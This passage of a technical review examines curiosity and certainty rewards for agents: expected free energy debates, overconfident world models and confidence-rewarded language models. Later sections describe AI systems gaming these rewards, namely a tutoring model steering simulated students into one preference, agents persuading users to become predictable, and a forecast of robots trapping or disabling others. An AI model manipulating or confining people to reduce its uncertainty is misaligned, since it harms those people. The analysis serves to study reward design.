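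The experiments compare the weight of 1 with a planner that ignores information, using the same search and horizon, and with larger weights. In Tileworld, a target is hidden in one cell of a grid. Each scan costs 1 point and indicates, with 80% reliability, which of two groups of cells contains the target. Choosing the right cell earns 10 points and choosing a wrong one loses 50. In RockSample, a standard benchmark, a rover checks rocks from a distance and decides which to sample. The inspection task involves finding faulty components, and the two-state test is a small problem with payoffs of only +1 and −1. Average rewards were:

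| Task | No information term | Weight 1 | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tileworld, 6×6 | −21.47 | −21.13 | −24.31 (weight 100) |
| RockSample, 5×5 grid, 3 rocks | 14.00 | 15.67 | 15.67 (weight 5) |
| RockSample, 7×7 grid, 4 rocks | 14.39 | 15.47 | 13.47 (weight 5) |
| RockSample, 7×7 grid, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 (weight 5) |
| RockSample, 11×11 grid, 11 rocks | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.66 (weight 5) |
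| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 (weight 5) |
| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 (weight 5) |
| Two-state test | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.40 (weight 50) |

The clearest success is on an 8×8 Tileworld, where the agent with a weight of 1 on the information term finds the target 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the planner without the term. The planner looks only two steps ahead, and each scan subtracts 1 point. One scan raises the probability of the best cell from 1.6% to 2.5%, which improves the expected payoff by only 0.56 points, and a second scan doesn't make up the loss. Four scans improve the expected payoff by 5.2 points for a penalty of 4, so a planner with a longer horizon would start scanning without any information term. In this task, the term makes up for short-sighted planning. With a weight of 100, the agent finds the target 98% of the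 time but uses more scans.

The two-state test shows the opposite problem. Each look subtracts 0.1 points and is right 75% of the time. The planner without an information term looks 3.2 times on average and answers correctly 90.5% of the time, while the planner with an information weight of 1 looks 5.6 times and is right 97.1% of the time. The extra accuracy adds 0.13 points and the extra looks subtract 0.23, so they reduce total reward. The second planner still takes them because going from about 90% certainty to 96% also lowers the belief entropy by 0.17 nats, which outweighs the lost reward. If all the rewards and penalties were ten times larger, the same reduction in entropy would no longer be enough.

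Cooper and Velasquez acknowledge this over-exploration and advise against the method when right and wrong answers have rewards of similar size. They describe a weight of 1 as near the best for reward wherever mistakes carry large penalties. Their results support a weaker claim, since a weight of 5 gives both higher reward and higher accuracy when there are 16 components to inspect. In 100 random two-state problems, a weight of 1 came within 5% or half a point of the best reward in 9% of problems at a horizon of one step and 32% at three. It is a reasonable default for choosing between tests when a designer can't tune the weight, but none of these tasks lets the agent make the hidden state easier to know by changing it.

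### Settling at one food source

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote study a world where the hidden state does change. Each of the two food sources in their grid switches between full and empty with probability 0.2 per step, like the lamps in the earlier example. The agent can hold up to 30 units of energy. It loses one at each step, gains 15 by standing on a full source, and dies at zero. It has no preference among positions or among energy levels above zero, but it strongly avoids zero energy.

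An inverse temperature, $d$, determines how consistently the agent picks the action with the lowest expected free energy. At low values, the agent acts fairly randomly and uses both sources. From about $d = 2$ upward, it settles at one source. At $d = 10$, it spends 99.8% of its time at that source and survives for an average of 4,883 steps, compared with 539 at $d = 0.5$.

The comparison with the agent that maximizes the variety of its future actions is fairer at $d = 0.8$, where the two agents live for about the same time and act with similar randomness. At this setting, the active-inference agent travels between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps and stands on food 41% of the time. The other agent travels between them 13.3 times per thousand steps and stands on food 26% of the time.

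Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that being at a food source lowers both risk and ambiguity. Eating keeps the agent away from zero energy, and the agent can tell whether a source is full only when it is there. Their explanation fits the results, but risk in their formula covers only position and energy, both of which the agent can see. The risk term doesn't reward varied readings of the food, so risk and ambiguity don't add up to information gain. The ambiguity term favors standing at a source even if the agent already knows what is there.

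In this world, a reward for information gain would probably keep the agent in place too. Standing at a source provides 0.722 bits per step because the food keeps changing. Walking to the opposite corner takes eight steps and provides about 1 bit on arrival, while staying put for eight steps provides 5.8. If the food never changed, information gain would be zero after one look at each source, but low ambiguity would still attract the agent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote suggest that the ambiguity term would make agents explore more widely in richer worlds. Information gain would do that, but an agent that minimizes ambiguity may just go where the readings are clearest.

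In their appendix, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote partly test whether the agent's survival depends on its preferences by varying the penalty for being dead. When the penalty is zero, agents with $d$ below about 2.5 rate a nearly dead state as better than a well-fed one, and they starve. When it is 1,382, which matches the agent's stated preference against zero energy, they become very cautious and live much longer. The main experiments use a penalty of 100, chosen because the agent then both survives and explores.

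Preferences therefore matter for the more random agents, but at high values of $d$, changing the cost of death makes almost no difference. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say this is because the cost shifts the scores of all actions by nearly the same amount. The ambiguity term could also contribute, since it attracts the agent to food regardless of that cost. Running the agent without that term would show how much of its behavior comes from preferences. Even then, the experiment would be about the agent's control over its own energy, because no action makes the food supply steadier.

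### Does free energy imply curiosity?

Supporters of active inference, such as Seth and colleagues, often present the information term as a consequence of applying the free-energy principle to the future. If that is right, curiosity needs no separate justification, and its weight relative to preferences isn't a free choice.

Millidge and colleagues dispute the derivation. In perception, free energy compares the updated belief with the agent's model of states and observations. Keeping the same comparison for a future step, and averaging over the observations that might arrive, gives what they call the free energy of the future:

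$$\mathrm{FEF}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{s,o}\big[\log b^{o}(s) - \log \tilde p(o, s)\big]$$

Here $\tilde p(o,s)$ is the biased model. Expected free energy has the predicted belief $\bar b(s)$ in place of the updated belief $b^o(s)$, and this substitution is the same as subtracting the information gain:

$$\mathrm{EFE}(a) = \mathrm{FEF}(a) - \text{information gain}$$

Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy contains the information term "by construction". They point out that subtracting this term usually turns an upper bound on expected surprise into a lower bound, so minimizing expected free energy no longer guarantees low surprise.

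They go further and say that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. Whether it does depends on how one writes the biased model. If the model combines a biased sensor rule with the predicted belief, information gain appears as a cost. If the model is $C(o)\,b^o(s)$, as in expected free energy, the updated beliefs cancel and leave only the preference term, which neither rewards nor penalizes information gain.

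This also matters for Cooper and Velasquez's argument. If the information term comes from subtracting information gain once, one could equally well subtract half or twice as much. The weight of 1 is then part of the definition of expected free energy, and the free-energy principle doesn't by itself explain why an agent should use that definition.

The replacement that Millidge and colleagues propose, the KL divergence between the futures the agent predicts and those it prefers, also has a problem. With the biased model $C(o)\,b^o(s)$, the beliefs cancel again, and the objective reduces to risk without ambiguity. An agent with flat preferences then seeks varied readings whether or not they carry information about the hidden state. In the lamp example, using a broken sensor that answers at random would score as well as randomizing the lamp. Millidge and colleagues note that their objective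 favors places where observations are uncertain, but they present this as an additional reason to explore.

### Preferences over states

Researchers also disagree about which formula counts as expected free energy. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) compares four versions from the literature. One replaces the preference over observations with a preference over hidden states, $C(s)$, so that risk becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar b\,\|\,C)$. The paper finds that this version has a known justification, in which an agent aims to reach its preferred distribution of states, but that the version with information gain can't be derived from it. Starting from preferences over observations yields all four, two of them as upper bounds, but has no known justification.

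The difference affects behavior. Suppose an agent prefers the lamp to be on and off equally often, and knows that it is on. With the 90% sensor, leaving the lamp alone scores 1.469 bits and randomizing it scores 0.469, so the advantage of randomizing grows from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. The agent would randomize the lamp even if its sensor gave random answers and looking taught it nothing. This version rewards an uncertain prediction in itself, because that prediction matches the agent's preference for half on and half off. It therefore opposes the certainty reward even more directly than information gain does.

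Using preferences over both hidden states and observations restricts which preferences an agent can have. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor is right 60% of the time, and the agent's preferences assign a probability of 80% to one of its two readings. No distribution of hidden states could produce that, since the sensor would give that reading only 60% of the time even if the hidden state always matched it. Solving the equations gives the two hidden states "probabilities" of 2 and −1. A designer can either choose compatible preferences or give up the link between the formulas.

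Much can depend on the details of the term. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) trained neural-network agents on a task with images of simple shapes. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of choosing actions, and only agents that maximized reward solved the task. An agent that minimized expected free energy seems to have settled on always moving down. Its world model became very good at predicting the result of that action but stayed uncertain about the others.

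In that agent, the term that should have encouraged exploration rewarded a small difference between the predicted belief and the updated one, which is information gain with its sign reversed. The agent became certain by doing something dull, much like an agent that minimizes the entropy of its observations. This result is more a warning about implementation than evidence against the formula with the correct sign.

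### Putting curiosity in the prior

The most developed reply to the criticism of the derivation is *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), which keeps ordinary free energy as the only objective and changes the agent's model instead. Along with the agent's preferences, the model includes "epistemic priors". One raises the probability of plans whose resulting states are hard to predict, another raises the probability of states that give clear observations, and a third raises the probability of observations that reveal the model's unknown parameters. Minimizing free energy with these priors is the same as minimizing the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a penalty for changing its beliefs.

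An earlier version, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), concludes that this restores the theory's alignment with the free-energy principle. The paper shows that one kind of calculation can handle both perception and planning, which is useful because general-purpose inference software can then do the planning. But it doesn't explain why an agent should have those priors. The formulas for these priors already contain the entropies that the derivation has to produce, so curiosity is still built in, but in the model instead of the objective.

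*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) defends expected free energy on different grounds. It describes the quantity as information gain with added costs or constraints, which combines Bayesian decision theory with the theory of choosing informative experiments. This is a good reason to use the formula for an agent that aims both to gain information and to keep costs low, and it doesn't require deriving one aim from the other.

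Nuijten and colleagues tested agents with and without epistemic priors in a T-shaped maze, where one arm holds a reward and a cue elsewhere reveals which. The agent with the priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always chose the rewarded arm. Two otherwise similar agents without the priors never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time.

A second maze adds random movements, so the best action depends on where the agent ends up. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in every episode there, while a standard planner that minimized expected free energy succeeded in 61%. The standard planner compares fixed sequences of actions, which can't include "go left if the cue points left". It therefore undervalued the cue and visited it only 66% of the time.

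The third task was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only nearby cells. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of episodes, taking 30.7 steps on average. One of the two agents without these priors also succeeded in 89%, taking 27.3 steps on average. The other succeeded in only 4%, because it lacked a correction needed to plan several steps ahead in this task. The key and door come into view as an agent moves around, so it doesn't need a separate incentive to look for them.

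## Wrong beliefs and people made predictable

An agent computes its belief entropy from its own belief, without checking that belief against the world, so it can earn a high reward for certainty while being wrong. If the hidden state includes a person, the agent can also become correctly certain in an unwelcome way, by making that person easier to predict.

### Sharp and wrong

Log loss is a standard penalty for forecasts. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever turned out to be true. If each hidden state $s$ has a true probability $p(s)$ given the evidence, and the agent's belief is $b(s)$, the expected log loss splits in the same way as average surprise did in the dark room:

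$$-\sum_s p(s)\log_2 b(s) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,b)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that the evidence leaves even for someone who interprets it perfectly. The second is the agent's error. The certainty reward misses the error because it averages the logarithm over the agent's belief instead of over the truth. Entropy equals expected loss when the belief is correct, but otherwise the two can move in opposite directions, as they do here for a proposition that is true half the time:

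| Agent's belief that it is true | Belief entropy (bits) | Error (bits) | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

Raising the belief from 50% to 99% improves the certainty reward by 0.92 bits but makes the forecast 2.33 bits worse. A 99% belief in something that is true 99% of the time also has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the reward is the same for a well-founded belief and a baseless one.

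The problem disappears if the agent has the true transition and observation rules. Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks*, give their planner these rules. Its agent has a task to complete but also tries to find out whether some event, such as an intrusion, has occurred. If $Z$ is the answer, $y$ is a history of observations and actions, and $\psi$ stands for the policy's parameters, then the uncertainty changes with the policy as follows:

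$$\nabla_\psi H(Z \mid Y) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(Z \mid Y = y)\,\nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(y)\big]$$

The policy affects how often each history occurs, but not how uncertain the agent should be after a given history. An agent that learns its world model has no such guarantee.

### Overconfident world models

Recent experiments show that learned models can be confident about things they have never seen. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, trained four kinds of world model in a first-person maze, then opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training. They tested whether the entropy of the model's predictions was higher in the new room than in familiar places. A score of 1 means that it always was, and 0.5 is chance:

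| World model | Prediction entropy | Evidence-based doubt |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| EMERALD | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Prediction entropy was below chance for three of the four models, meaning the new room tended to look more familiar than the rest of the maze. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the agent seeing the room through familiar walls, which gave a sharp prediction. In another test, prediction entropy signaled none of 20 falls.

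The last column shows their proposed remedy, which treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence. Training lets the evidence fade for combinations of state and action that the model hasn't experienced. With their example setting, doubt is $2/(2+S)$, where $S$ is the total evidence, so 198 units of evidence leave 1% doubt and 2 units leave 50%. Two equally sharp predictions can therefore have different amounts of doubt. This measure raised an alarm before all 20 falls.

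Errors can also build up when a model predicts many steps ahead without new observations. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in Dreamer-type models predicting 50 steps ahead on four simulated movement tasks. They measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five networks. The predictions could drift away from what really happened and toward situations common in training, where the networks agreed, so uncertainty fell while the error remained high. Berger and colleagues caution that their plots of this drift are qualitative.

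An agent that has lost sight of a goat relies on the same sort of prediction. Its belief might settle on the places where goats usually are and grow more certain the longer the goat is gone. Neither study trained an agent on the certainty reward, so this is an inference about errors that such an agent could exploit.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends ensembles because a single network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. But ensembles also did badly in Wen and colleagues' maze test, scoring below chance in seven of nine cases. Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement is reliable for single-step predictions, which is how IC2's exploration policy uses it, but not for long ones. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports that even visually convincing models hallucinate when conditions differ from those in training.

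### When the reward can change the model

These errors arise by accident, but an agent could also have an incentive to create them. If the certainty reward helps train the world model, the model can raise the reward by becoming overconfident.

Suppose a model is trained to predict a hidden fair coin by minimizing expected log loss plus $w$ times the entropy of its belief. Up to $w = 1$, the best belief under this objective is 50% heads. At $w = 2$, it is about 90% heads or about 90% tails. Compared with 50%, either belief adds 0.74 bits of expected log loss but removes 0.53 bits of entropy, which count double at this weight.

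IC2 blocks this direct route because training its policy doesn't change the world model. Rhinehart and colleagues separated the two for simplicity, and note that earlier work with a single policy let the policy's gradients reach the model. But the policy still chooses some of the data the model learns from, so an agent that benefits from its model's ignorance has a reason to avoid observations that would correct the model.

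Some methods for training language models leave the direct route open by rewarding a model for confidence in its own output. The entropy concerns the next word, not a hidden state, so this is only an analogy, but the reward does adjust the same network that produces the entropy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models this way on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. One model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave these results on a 500-problem test:

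| Training steps | Right answers | Wrong answers | Answers in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 205 | 67 |
| 20 | 289 | 206 | 3 |
| 40 | 235 | 261 | 2 |

The model's early benchmark gains came from formatting. After that, it got more answers wrong and used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first corrected the model's underconfidence and then made it overconfident.

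Results elsewhere are mixed. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding confidence improved reasoning, and one mathematics-trained model in *No Free Lunch* kept improving throughout. Sharpening probably helps when a model's favored answer is usually right. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) warns that rewarding low entropy alone can make a model collapse, since low entropy often goes with repetitive loops. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a similar risk in writing tasks, where rewarding confidence favors formulaic text.

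### Scoring beliefs against known answers

A designer who knows the right answers during training can reward accuracy instead of sharpness. Schneider, de Farias and colleagues (2025), in *APPLE*, do this for simulated robots that explore objects mostly by touch. At each step, the agent moves its sensor and predicts some property of the object, such as its shape. Its reward is

$$\tilde r_t = r(h_t, a_t) - \ell(y^*_t, y_t)$$

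where $y^*_t$ is the true answer, $y_t$ is the prediction, $\ell$ is the prediction loss, and $r$ is a separate term that they use only to regulate movement. If $\ell$ is log loss, a 99% belief in a proposition that is true half the time scores an average of −3.33 bits, instead of the −0.08 it would get from the certainty reward.

The policy and the predictor share much of one network, so the reward shapes the representation behind the belief. This is less dangerous than with the certainty reward, because unfounded confidence increases the loss. In a task where the agent identifies digits by touch, two versions of the method reached 87% and 89% accuracy on unfamiliar digits, compared with about 74% for an agent that moved at random but still learned to predict. On a harder task, finding a wrench and estimating its position, one version was off by an average of 1.9 centimeters and 13 degrees.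 The other did little better than random movement, although Schneider and colleagues hadn't tuned either version for this task.

This remedy is only partial. Someone has to choose the property and supply its true value, so the agent no longer tries to learn about the hidden state in general. Once training ends, the agent must rely on its own predictions and may again be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions.

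A simulator can sometimes provide a stricter check by computing the belief that the evidence justifies. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a reward variant in which a language-model agent lists the possibilities it still considers open, and the simulator scores the list against the exact belief. A list twice as long as it should be scores about as badly as one that omits half the probability. This scoring discourages both vagueness and false confidence, but it works only where the exact belief can be computed.

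### Robots, animals and people

An agent can also make its predictions accurate by controlling what it predicts, so accuracy doesn't make the objective safe. Rhinehart and colleagues raise this concern about their niche-based rewards. They expect that if several robots with such a reward shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, an agent might also trap or destroy living things. They make an exception for cases where the agent estimates that cooperating would better avoid future uncertainty.

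This is a forecast rather than an experimental result. The agents in the experiments did stop things that were moving, by freezing particles and boxes and shooting monsters in a game, but nothing in those worlds could cooperate or be harmed.

As with the goat, the agent's behavior depends on the exact reward. Minimizing belief entropy may lead an agent only to surveil a person by following them everywhere, while minimizing visitation entropy favors confining them.

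The exception for cooperation is also narrow, because it protects a person only while the agent needs their help. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and the agent can't see which. The person also keeps two lamps switched off that would otherwise flicker at random, out of the agent's sight. Leaving the person free gives the agent 1 bit of uncertainty, while locking the person in a known room gives it 2 bits, one for each lamp, so the agent does better by leaving the person free. But if the agent learns to keep the lamps off itself, it can lock the person up and have no uncertainty.

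### Steadier electricity use

Predictable human behavior can also be a deliberate design goal. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, simulated an office in which a controller sets electricity prices for each hour of the day. Workers respond by shifting their consumption. The controller's main reward is for reducing the energy bill, and a SMiRL bonus adds a reward for steady consumption:

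$$r_{\text{SMiRL}} = -\sum_h \Big[\ln \sigma_h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_h^2\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of consumption in hour $h$ so far, and $z_h$ is the number of standard deviations between the day's consumption in that hour and the average for that hour. Consumption two standard deviations from the average lowers the bonus by 2. The controller can also raise the bonus over time by reducing how much consumption varies.

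Arnold and colleagues wanted to avoid confronting people with an unstable system and expected predictability to speed up learning. With the bonus weighted at 0.12, consumption was steadier and the controller reached its final energy reward in about half the time. Weights of 0.25 or more gave worse results than no bonus, and a weight of 0.01 made little difference.

The controller also pushed consumption into the period just before prices rose. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid at large scale, but they attribute them to the simulation, in which workers respond to high prices by shifting their usage and nothing penalizes a new peak. This defense is fair, since the controller without the bonus also moved consumption out of the expensive hours. However, the bonus rewards repeated patterns whether or not they are good.

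This is evidence about surprise minimization, not belief entropy. The controller observes consumption directly, and steadiness is only part of its reward. The workers are simulated, so the study can't show how real people would respond or whether they would welcome the change.

### Learning about a user

Language-model agents provide a closer test, because what a user wants is a hidden state that the agent has to infer. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach simulated students. Each student preferred either stories or hands-on activities, and the setup treated this preference as fixed. A second language model, which stayed unchanged during training, read the conversation and estimated the probability of each preference.

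The teacher received a general reward for the quality of the conversation, plus a reward based on those estimates. Some versions rewarded the probability given to the true preference, or its increase from one turn to the next. Another rewarded low entropy in the estimate, which is the certainty reward plus a constant. A third language model then judged which of two teachers adapted better to the student. These are the win rates against a teacher without the extra reward:

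| Extra reward | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer hands-on activities |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in accuracy | 94% | 56.5% |
| Increase in log accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy at each turn | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| Information gain | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| Low entropy | 0.5% | 96% |

The low-entropy teacher did extremely well with one group and almost always lost with the other. In a published example, a student says stories and games work best. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and suggests experiments. The student then claims to learn best by doing things.

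Wan and colleagues infer from the win rates and the conversation that the teacher was trying to convince the second model that every student belonged to one type, which they call "controlling behavior". The inference is plausible, but the win rates measure how well the teacher adapted, not whether it misled the second model. Wan and colleagues also say that the general reward encouraged similar behavior because it ignored the student's preference.

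If their explanation is right, the teacher combined the two failures. The preference was fixed, and a fixed hidden state gives an agent with an exact belief no reason for control. An exact belief would also account for the possibility that a student was only going along with the teacher's suggestion. An estimator that ignored this possibility could treat the student's agreement as evidence of a preference. Preventing the reward from changing the estimator therefore isn't enough if the agent can still produce misleading evidence.

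The information-gain reward doesn't use the true preference either, yet the teacher trained on it beat the baseline with both groups. This complicates the case for always rewarding accuracy, because a reward that leaves out the true preference can lead to this kind of failure but doesn't always.

The constant in the entropy reward makes the reward zero or positive at every turn, so an agent that can prolong the conversation gains by doing so. Without the constant, the reward is never positive, and the agent gains by ending the conversation early. Wan and colleagues saw the first effect with their per-turn accuracy reward, which led to longer and worse conversations. They avoided it by rewarding only improvements in accuracy.

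### Traits an agent can change

Rewarding accuracy addresses false evidence, but a different problem arises if the agent can change the trait itself. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer stories or hands-on activities. The agent can ask, and gets the right answer 90% of the time. Or it can argue for hands-on activities, which converts 95% of the users who prefer stories and leaves the others as they were. If the agent's belief is exact, the results in bits are:

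| What the agent does | Belief entropy about the current preference | Log loss on the current preference | Log loss on the original preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Persuades | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |

Persuasion ranks first under both the certainty reward and the accuracy reward if the target is the user's current preference. The agent's belief about what the user wants now is accurate because the agent has changed what the user wants. Scoring predictions against the user's initial preference reverses the ranking. Persuasion merges two kinds of user into one, which makes the current preference easier to predict but reveals nothing about the initial one.

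APPLE's formula has the same loophole, since it uses the true answer at the current step. This is harmless when the property is a digit's identity, which touching can't change.

Many user traits are harder to classify. Wan and colleagues also designed an exercise-advice task in which the relevant traits include age, physical limitations and motivation. A conversation might change someone's motivation but not their age. They tested the task with a scripted agent that asked fixed questions, so the results don't show what a trained agent would do.

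*Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) concerns an agent that asks what kind of diagram a user wants. The agent's reward is the drop in the entropy of its belief, and it treats an attribute as completely certain once the user's answer has fixed it. It therefore earns 2 bits for an attribute with four equally common values. It would get the same 2 bits whether the user already had a preference or accepted the first option the agent suggested, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer an open question to a leading one.

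*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead values a question by estimating how much the answer would improve a household robot's performance of its task. To make this estimate before asking, the robot samples preferences the user might have and uses a language model to forecast how a user with each of them would answer. Each forecast holds the sampled preference fixed, so changing the user's mind adds nothing to a question's estimated value. The forecast answer can also be that several options would be fine, in which case the robot doesn't need to narrow them down to one.
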